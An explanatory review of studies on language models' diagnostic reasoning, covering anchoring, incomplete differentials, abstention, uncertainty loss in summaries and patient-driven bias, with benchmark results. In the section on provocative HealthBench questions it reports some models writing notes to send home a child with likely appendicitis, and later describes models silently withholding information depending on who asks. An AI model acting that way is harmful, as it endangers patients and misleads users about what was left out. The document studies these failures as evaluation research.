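For every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly in about 54. In the second case of those 54 pairs, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, switched to the right one in 16 and gave another wrong answer in 10. In more than a third of its errors, its reasoning never mentioned the deciding finding. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little or explained it away to fit the first diagnosis.

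Chen and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to these traps. They argue that stronger models learn stronger expectations about common diseases and so overlook exceptions more easily. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also solved more complete pairs than any other unaided model in the study.

The design may exaggerate the problem. The cases come from an artificial dataset, and Chen and colleagues chose ones in which the two leading diseases were almost equally probable. They then changed only the deciding findings, so much of the description still fits the first disease. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96%, but the paper doesn't report how doctors score on the same task, and they might also keep the old diagnosis in many pairs.

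### How far a new fact should shift a diagnosis

Medical schools test this skill with script concordance testing. Each question gives a short case and a possible diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

For example, the case might give only the eye signs of the man with the torn artery, with cluster headache as the possible diagnosis. The new fact is that his pain has lasted three days without a break. Experts may disagree about the exact answer, so the usual scoring method compares each response with those of an expert panel. The panel's most common answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one. The table shows the scores from an invented panel of ten for this question and for a second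 one, in which the new fact is that the man wears reading glasses.

| Answer | Steady pain: experts | Steady pain: points | Reading glasses: experts | Reading glasses: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 9 | 1 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model scores 1.17 points if it ignores both facts and answers 0 twice, and 1 point if it overreacts to both and answers −2 twice. To get full marks, it must treat the pain as strong evidence and the glasses as irrelevant.

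McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, collected 750 such questions from ten sets used in several countries. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training. The final version, in *NEJM AI*, covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the sets, but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

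The models chose the extremes of the scale too often, and they often changed a diagnosis when a new fact should have made no difference. Liam McCoy, who led the study, found that they had particular trouble with "red herrings", irrelevant facts that experienced doctors quickly dismiss. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models tried to justify such facts instead of dismissing them.

This result complicates the view, because a model that ignores conflicting findings should shift its diagnosis too little, and these models often shifted it too far. Either mistake can still lead to a poorly fitting diagnosis. For example, a model that treats a runny nose as strong evidence for sinusitis will need much more contrary evidence to drop that diagnosis. The more defensible claim is that models give findings too much or too little weight.

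Models trained to reason step by step overused the extreme answers, and o1-preview scored below the older GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest, so such training doesn't always make the problem worse.

#### The same test on emergency patients

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to real emergency records. Its results have since been updated with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emergency physician turned 194 patients' notes into cases that unfold in stages, each with three to five competing diagnoses. At every stage, the model receives new evidence, such as a blood test or a scan, scores its effect on a diagnosis and ranks the diagnoses again.

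This is hard for doctors too. Two emergency physicians who independently scored the same evidence gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses agreed better, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5.2's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the doctors' consensus. The comparison is rough because the second correlation is with a consensus rather than an individual doctor, but it suggests that the model's rankings matched the doctors' less closely than the doctors' rankings matched each other.

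An additional experiment gave the models the physicians' explanations of what each piece of evidence meant. One explanation was that a fast heartbeat is a nonspecific sign that fever or dehydration can also cause. Although the explanations added no facts about the patient, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 ranked the right diagnosis first in 86% of cases with them, up from 70%, and in 88% when it also kept the explanations from earlier stages.

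This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the model already had the findings and improved when told how much they mattered. But the explanations may also have revealed part of the answer. One described pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, as the least likely diagnosis. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped partly by drawing attention to the most relevant diagnosis.

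They also checked whether each model's rankings followed from its own judgements. Whenever the standard version of GPT-5.2 scored a fact as making a diagnosis more or less likely, it moved that diagnosis up or down its ranking accordingly. Its mistakes therefore seem to have come from misjudging the evidence rather than from ranking diagnoses inconsistently with its scores. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help with this, and Claude's reasoning version ranked the diagnoses slightly worse than the standard one.

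### Listing the alternatives

A model that settles on a familiar pattern should also be poor at saying what else the patient might have. In the PrIME-LLM test, models did worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 29 published cases to 21 models and collected 16,254 responses. Each case began with basic facts such as age, sex and symptoms, and examination findings and test results came later. Medical students graded the answers at each stage. A model that gave a poor list at the start still received the information for the next stage.

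Every model failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Failure rates for the final diagnosis ranged from 9% to 39% across models. Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital system, states in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the paper's figures support this only for the best.

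The 80% figure makes the models' performance sound worse than it is, because the scoring gives no partial credit. If the reference list for a painful Horner syndrome contains carotid dissection, cluster headache and a mass in the neck, a model that names only the first two fails. The model's incomplete list would still have led to a scan for the man with the torn artery.

The study's overall score suggests that many of the lists counted as failures were partly right. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on the five spokes of a wheel, joined the points to form a pentagon and used its area as the score. Assuming that a perfect model scores 100%, this equals the average of the five products of neighbouring accuracies. A model with 20% accuracy on the lists and perfect accuracy in the other four areas would score (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 68%. But GPT-5 and Grok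 4 scored 78%, which requires at least 45% accuracy on the lists.

Two more objections concern how far the results generalise. The models worked with extended reasoning and web search switched off, so they may do better in ordinary use. The many responses also all come from the same 29 cases, and asking more models about those patients does not show how the models would do with different ones.

The researchers mainly reply that final answers are the wrong thing to measure. Arya Rao, the lead author, says in the press release that models do well once the data is complete but "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Marc Succi, the corresponding author, defends testing in stages by arguing that exam-style answers leave out much of a doctor's work, such as handling uncertainty while the information changes.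 These are good reasons to test the lists, but they don't justify treating a nearly complete list like a useless one. On the settings, Succi concludes only that "off-the-shelf" models are not ready to work unsupervised.

### Stopping the search too early

Rao and colleagues' test gave models the next findings automatically, but in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) required models to ask for them. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay and a final stage with detailed genetic results. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

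Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 32 models, at 68% overall. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when some requested just one or two results. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), although this doesn't prove that requesting more would have improved a given model's score.

Seventeen of the models showed their full reasoning, so the researchers could check it for mistakes. They found errors in 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning, or 8.8%. The most common was search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation, followed by premature closure and anchoring. Anchoring means holding on to a first impression despite contradictory information, so it comes closest to the error in the cluster headache example.

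| Model | Pieces of reasoning with an error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 5 | 1.7% each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 26.7% |

The best models made very few of these errors, which supports the view that the problem is fading. But newer models did not always make fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the difference was only six errors to one, in 60 pieces of reasoning per model.

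The 8.8% probably understates how often the models misused the evidence. It excludes missed key findings, which are central to the pattern-matching view, as well as incomplete investigations and wrong diagnoses, because other parts of the study covered them. The annotator was also one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked only a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning themselves. A model can easily overlook a mistake in reasoning that sounds good, as most of this reasoning did. In the same annotation, 91% of it reached a published threshold for high quality, while the 32 models' overall scores averaged only 56%.

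Models often failed to fully correct a wrong first diagnosis. In 323 runs the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of those runs (66%) the last-round diagnosis was still not fully right. The best models corrected their mistakes far more often. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

However, many of the final answers were vague rather than wrong. Models often identified the right type of cancer but left out the genetic subtype that determines treatment. This is like answering "Horner syndrome" without looking for the cause. Such an answer can harm the patient as much as a wrong cause, but the remedy is for the model to request the missing tests, not to pay more attention to the findings it already has.

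### How two papers from April 2026 can both be right

Rao and colleagues published their results in the same month as the *Science* study in which o1 outperformed doctors. The two papers seem to contradict each other because they scored different things. Suppose a model reads about the man with the torn artery and lists cluster headache, carotid dissection and migraine. The list gets full marks on the *Science* study's scale because it includes the right diagnosis. It fails Rao and colleagues' test if the reference list also includes a tumour at the top of the lung. Neither score reflects that the model's first choice, cluster headache, conflicts with three days of steady pain.

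The papers also used different standards, since the *Science* study compared o1 with doctors and Rao and colleagues compared models with a reference answer. A model can therefore beat doctors and still leave most lists incomplete, if the doctors would have done so too.

The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that o1's lead over the doctors on the *Science* study's emergency patients faded between triage and admission, although only the information had changed. This would fit a model that is better at thinking of possibilities than at using findings to choose between them. But o1 still learned from the findings, since its accuracy rose too. The doctors gained more, and they had more room for improvement.

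It is still disputed whether newer models weigh conflicting findings better or mainly have more knowledge and produce better lists. The answer depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did about as well as doctors on M-ARC, where the conflicting fact makes the habitual answer unreasonable, but in MedEinst it kept the first case's diagnosis for the second case in 61% of the pairs whose first case it had got right. Models may have learned to detect an impossibility before learning to give proper weight to a finding that only makes another diagnosis more likely. The newest models in any of these tests date from early 2026, so later ones may have improved on both. Giving doctors and each new generation of models paired cases like those in MedEinst would answer the question more directly than either of the April papers does.

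## The view that models answer when they should say they cannot tell

A model could correctly assign equal probability to cluster headache and carotid dissection based on the findings, and still answer "cluster headache". On this view, the model's error is giving a firm diagnosis where a careful doctor would ask another question or order a scan, and it happens because training and tests reward an answer over "I cannot tell".

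More medical knowledge won't remove this error either, because the eye signs of Horner syndrome alone don't establish its cause. The model will keep naming a cause until someone trains or instructs it to abstain, meaning to decline to name a diagnosis, ask for more information or refer the case to a person.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. It compares language models to students taking an exam where a blank answer earns no marks and a wrong answer loses none. Students should always guess on such an exam, and so should a model whose developers want a high score.

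In the invented calculation for a painful Horner syndrome, cluster headache had a 50% chance once the patient had mentioned neck pain. The expected score for naming that diagnosis depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Scoring | Expected score for "cluster headache" | Score for "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Right 1, wrong −3 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 | 0 |

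Under the usual scoring, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by answering than by abstaining. With a penalty, answering scores better only above a certain confidence. For a confidence threshold of t, the penalty must be t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. At the starting odds, when cluster headache had an 80% chance, naming it would score an average of 0.2 points with a penalty of 3 (0.8 − 0.6) and −1 with a penalty of 9 (0.8 − 1.8), compared with 0 for abstaining. The possibility of a torn artery probably justifies the higher penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between questions and users.

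They looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also show that learning to predict text, the first stage of training, produces errors on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. This matters less for the Horner case, because a model has been trained on a great deal of text about cluster headache but lacks information about the patient.

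A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes that every test question should state how errors count. As an example of the problem, it reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the instructions said that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more and scored higher than o4-mini.

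Kalai and colleagues then told four models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models apparently still answered too often because they overestimated how often they were right, which changing the reward in the prompt does not fix. These were trivia questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the problem is in medicine.

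### Taking away the right answer

A simple way to test whether a model will choose a diagnosis when none fits is to remove the correct option from a medical exam question. Suppose a question describes the man with the torn artery and offers cluster headache, migraine, sinusitis and conjunctivitis. A model that chooses cluster headache has given a poorly fitting diagnosis, even though the question contains enough information to tell that no option explains three days of pain after a fall.

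Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, and their accuracy was 9 to 38 percentage points lower on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%.

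Bedi and colleagues read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. Another possible explanation is that the model avoids "none of the other answers" because that option may seldom be correct on exams. The model had to pick an option, so the test did not measure whether it would decline to answer.

Two of the same researchers addressed this in a larger test. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set and shuffled these with the intact half. They told each model to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate, and the answer form included a way to abstain.

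The researchers also ran every question with a safety prompt, an added instruction to abstain unless the model was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The prompt ended, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was correct.

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
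|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The safety prompt cut these wrong choices from about 70% to 48% on average. In four of the models, accuracy on the intact questions fell by an average of only one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most but also lost noticeably more accuracy, so part of its gain came from abstaining on questions it could have answered.

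Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two most recent models in the test, chose an option most often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did so least often without the safety prompt. This fits the prediction that medical knowledge alone won't stop models from answering when they should say they cannot tell.

However, the 70% error rate may be too high. Exam questions often ask for the best option, so when that option is removed, the next best may be defensible. In the earlier study, the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, and Handler and colleagues describe no such check. If 32% of their altered questions also had a defensible answer, and the models always chose it, the error rate on the rest would be (70 − 32) ÷ 68, or about 56%, which is still more than half.

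"Premature closure" is also a loose name for the error this test measures. The questions gave the patient's complete history and left out only the right option, so a doctor who picked a wrong disease from the list would have made a mistake, but not by stopping too early.

### Choosing an option without believing it

A model may pick the least bad option because it treats picking one as the task. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested this with sums that the models could easily do. In one question, the sum was 0 + 0, the options were 1 and 4, and the instructions were to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was an option, but when it wasn't, GPT-4o never rejected the options or gave the correct total. In another version the options were unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose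 one every time.

If these models answer a sum with "chair", that is not good evidence that they believe the answer. The wording of the prompt can greatly affect whether a model objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected when the prompt gave no hint that the right answer might be missing, but it did so 99% of the time when the prompt warned of this. Góral and colleagues found a similar tendency to follow instructions in people.

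One comparison of models before and after further training tests the claim that training rewards answering. It found that training can either create or remove the habit of answering when a model should object. The basic version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which had learned only to predict text, objected or gave the right total in 99% of cases. After training on human preferences, it did so in 16%. But DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after training to follow instructions, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences.

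*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) makes a related objection to a *Nature Medicine* study, which reported that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It objects that the study's protocol forced the model to choose one of four letters and suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. Handler and colleagues' test is less open to this objection because it allowed models to abstain. Still, "choose the best answer" can mean "choose the best of these", and a model that follows that meaning may pick cluster headache without assigning it a high probability.

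If the models chose an option only because the prompt seemed to require one, clearer permission to abstain should solve the problem. The safety prompt gave that permission in the strongest terms, but the models still chose an option about half the time, so some of those choices probably reflect real overconfidence or a defensible second-best answer.

### Vague questions that sound harmless

Patients who message a chatbot don't give it a list of answers to choose from, so Handler and colleagues' tests with open-ended questions are closer to ordinary use. They used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In 181 of these, important information was missing but nothing sounded dangerous. Another 180 lacked information and might have been urgent. Of the rest, 250 had enough information for a direct answer and 250 called for some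 expression of doubt.

The models answered prematurely on 73–96% of vague questions that sounded low-risk, but on only 5–36% of vague ones that were potentially urgent. Handler and colleagues suggest that models react more readily to signs of danger than to missing information. A man who writes that his eyelid has drooped a little this week might get an explanation, while one who also mentions severe neck pain might be told to go to hospital. That would be a serious weakness, because a dissection can begin with mild complaints. In his first message, Orenstein blamed his pain on grinding his teeth.

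But this contrast comes partly from the scoring. A reply to a low-risk question failed if the model answered without asking for more information, whereas a reply to an urgent question failed only if the model gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. An urgent reply such as "This is cluster headache, but go to the emergency department now" could therefore pass even though its diagnosis was wrong and firmly stated. The lower failure rate on urgent questions shows that models often recognise an emergency, but it doesn't measure whether they keep the diagnosis open.

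The rule for low-risk questions was also strict. One patient described recurring hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes, interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. Handler and colleagues present this as an example of premature closure, although the model had not settled on one cause. They may have encouraged such replies by asking for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" in their baseline prompt.

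The last set contained 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the share of replies counted as premature, without and with a safety prompt. The prompt told the model to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when it lacked information.

| Model | All 861 HealthBench questions | Questions written to provoke errors |
|---|---|---|
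| GPT-5.4 | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The HealthBench average of 30% includes the 250 questions for which a direct answer was correct and so could not be premature. Excluding them raises the average to about 42%. The safety prompt did not make the models needlessly cautious on those 250 questions. They asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in an average of 3.5% of cases both with and without it.

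One of the provocative questions described a five-year-old with fever, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, and examination signs that strongly suggest appendicitis. It then told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied even with the safety prompt. Some of their replies named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so the error there was following a dangerous instruction rather than misdiagnosing the child.

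Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the multiple-choice questions and best on the provocative ones, so willingness to abstain is probably not a single trait that one test can measure. A hospital that chose a model by its score on altered exam questions could easily pick the wrong one for patients who push for an answer.

The open-ended results also depend on grading by models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every reply, including their own, and the main figures use GPT-5.4's grades. The two graders agreed fairly well on which replies were premature (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they may make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate on HealthBench under its own grading. Clinicians wrote the criteria, but Handler and colleagues acknowledge that automated grading may miss subtle clinical reasoning. The multiple-choice results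 don't have this problem because a computer can check whether a model selected an option.

### Questions with a decisive fact removed

A closer match to the Horner case would keep the right diagnosis on the list but remove the deciding finding. If the question omits how long the man's pain has lasted, cluster headache and carotid dissection may both remain plausible, and the model should say it can't tell. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) with a benchmark called MedAbstain. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete key facts from medical exam questions, and compared versions with and without an option to abstain.

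The researchers estimated the models' uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to the options. Adding an option to abstain raised this uncertainty more than removing essential facts did. This supports the view because it suggests that the form of the question affected the models more than the missing evidence did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on.

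Human reviewers checked a sample and judged that the model should abstain on 78% of the questions with deleted facts. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71% of the time, and Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstained unnecessarily.

That conclusion is too generous. If 78% of the questions called for abstention, a model that abstained at random would be right in about 78% of its abstentions. The sample may also have been very small. The published percentages would fit a set of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. The model clearly abstained too rarely, but the sample offers no evidence that it picked the right cases.

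### When "possible" becomes definite

A model can also give a firm diagnosis when nobody has asked it for one. For example, if an emergency doctor writes "possible cluster headache, dissection not excluded" and a model summarises the note as "cluster headache", the next doctor to read the summary sees a diagnosis that the first doctor never made.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, looked for this kind of change in 1,200 clinical documents. They marked 9,184 statements by how certain the writer was, using five levels: absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients. All three are smaller than the leading systems.

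The models left many statements out. Of those they kept, they turned 38–45% into definite claims and preserved the original level of certainty in only 34–46%. They rarely made a statement more doubtful. An instruction to preserve uncertainty reduced the share of definite claims to 24–29% in summaries, but the share was still 34–40% in text for patients. This is unfortunate because patients are less able than doctors to notice that a doubt has disappeared.

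These figures cover all five levels, so they do not mean that models turned two in five "possible" diagnoses into definite ones. Du and colleagues used software to extract the statements, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct, so some of the apparent changes may come from faulty labels.

Still, a lack of medical knowledge doesn't easily explain the result, since the source text already contained the doubt. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash also identified the level of certainty correctly in 78% of cases. The scoring argument doesn't explain it very well either, because a summary offers no obvious reward for guessing. Du and colleagues suggest that the models learned from texts in which writers had removed such qualifications for simplicity. If so, better scoring of exam questions might have no effect on this source of firm labels.

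### Getting a model to ask

The most useful abstentions tell the patient what information is missing. A reply such as "I can't tell yet. Is one pupil smaller in dim light?" would have helped Orenstein more than a plain refusal. BODHI, a method from an international group led by MIT researchers, tries to produce such replies using only prompts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, the model first estimates its own uncertainty, lists the missing information and any warning signs, and drafts one or two questions. It then writes a reply based on its confidence and the complexity of the case. If confidence is low and the case is complex, the reply should refer the decision to a human expert.

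Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 200 difficult written cases from HealthBench. The share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality improved much less. According to The Brighter Side of News, GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose from 2.5% to 19.1% and GPT-4o-mini's from zero to 2.2%, while both lost about 12 points for communication. The researchers argue that the benchmark may penalise the caution that makes a reply safer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar complaint about other tests.

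A model that asks a question in 97% of cases may have learned to always ask one. Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project's website, states that models should nearly always ask, so the test couldn't show whether BODHI would refrain from asking when the facts were sufficient. The figures also don't show whether the answers to those questions would have improved the diagnoses. Both models were small and already old when the paper appeared. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, tells Managed Healthcare Executive that the method has been tried only on vignettes. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* reports that the team plans to introduce it to clinicians in a Boston-area hospital group.

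Training models to withhold more could also backfire. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses IatroBench, a test in which six models responded to 60 clinical scenarios. The models gave different amounts of help depending on the user's apparent profession, even though the clinical facts stayed the same, and their replies to patients did not reveal that anything was missing. Such a model withholds information because of who is asking, not because the findings leave the diagnosis open. For example, it might mention carotid dissection to a doctor but not to a patient who has one.

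## The view that the fault lies in what the model is told

On this view, many poorly fitting diagnoses start with the patient's message. The patient leaves out the deciding finding, stresses a minor one or proposes a diagnosis, and the model builds on it. The writer of a test case decides which facts to include, but a patient at home has to choose them alone. A man with a torn carotid artery may mention his eyelid and the ache behind his eye, but not that the ache has lasted three days. He may also ask whether his cluster headaches have come back. Orenstein began his chat with his own theory about grinding his teeth.

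If this is right, the same model should do well with a full account and much worse with a patient's version of it.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

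The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
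|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

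The table only partly supports the claim that patients give chatbots poor information, though the study is often cited as evidence for it. On average, the models' success fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to rely on a participant's account. It fell by at least another 34 points between the model's replies and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The first row may also overstate the models' success, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list.

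Incomplete messages were still common. Of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a chat about the gallstones scenario in which the model suggested indigestion. The participant had reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came.

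Missing information can't explain the errors in some of the 30 chats. In two, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two more, it gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail.

The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have, and the chats took place between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson says in The Star that the company has since retired the model in the study, and that current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often. The extra questions should reduce the loss in the second row of the table, but nobody has repeated the experiment to check.

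### Two accounts of one brain bleed

Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck so stiff that it was hard to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and also mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

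Andrew Bean, who led the study, says in The Star that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the word "suddenly" is medically important here, because a severe headache that starts abruptly is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. The first participant didn't mention the sudden onset, and in that respect the case supports the view.

The first message was incomplete, which helps explain the wrong answer, but it was still alarming enough to make that answer unreasonable. It mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o's reply to the second participant linked both to a haemorrhage or meningitis. The model therefore had the relevant knowledge, and one question about how the headache began would have supplied the missing fact.

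### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

A patient may report every finding and still influence the model's diagnosis. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (June 2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang tested this with 1,273 MedQA exam questions, using GPT-4o mini to play the patient. For each question, the researchers picked the wrong answer that a patient would most plausibly believe.

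Each model then had two kinds of three-round consultation. In one, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed the wrong theory, emphasized the findings that fit it and played down the rest without leaving them out. The man with the torn artery might say that his cluster headaches are back, describe the eyelid at length and mention the three days of pain only briefly. After the third round, the model chose one of the four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

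The researchers also tried a remedy in which o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, read the transcript of the first model's conversation and chose the answer.

| Model in the conversation | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong theory | Wrong theory, o1-mini chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
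| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | – |

ChatGPT 3.5 was clearly swayed by the patient's theory. With a biased patient, 75% of its answers were wrong, and 81% of those errors matched the patient's theory, or 61% of all its answers. With a neutral patient, errors of any kind made up only 36% of its answers. The patient's theory must therefore account for at least a quarter of its answers to the biased patient.

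The evidence is weaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where 47% of the errors matched the theory. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected by chance, but they had deliberately chosen a tempting wrong answer, which would probably attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced this model.

Instructions in the prompt helped little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects worked best, with gains of 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias had mixed effects, and telling them to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six models worse. Making the models' wording less random didn't reliably help either.

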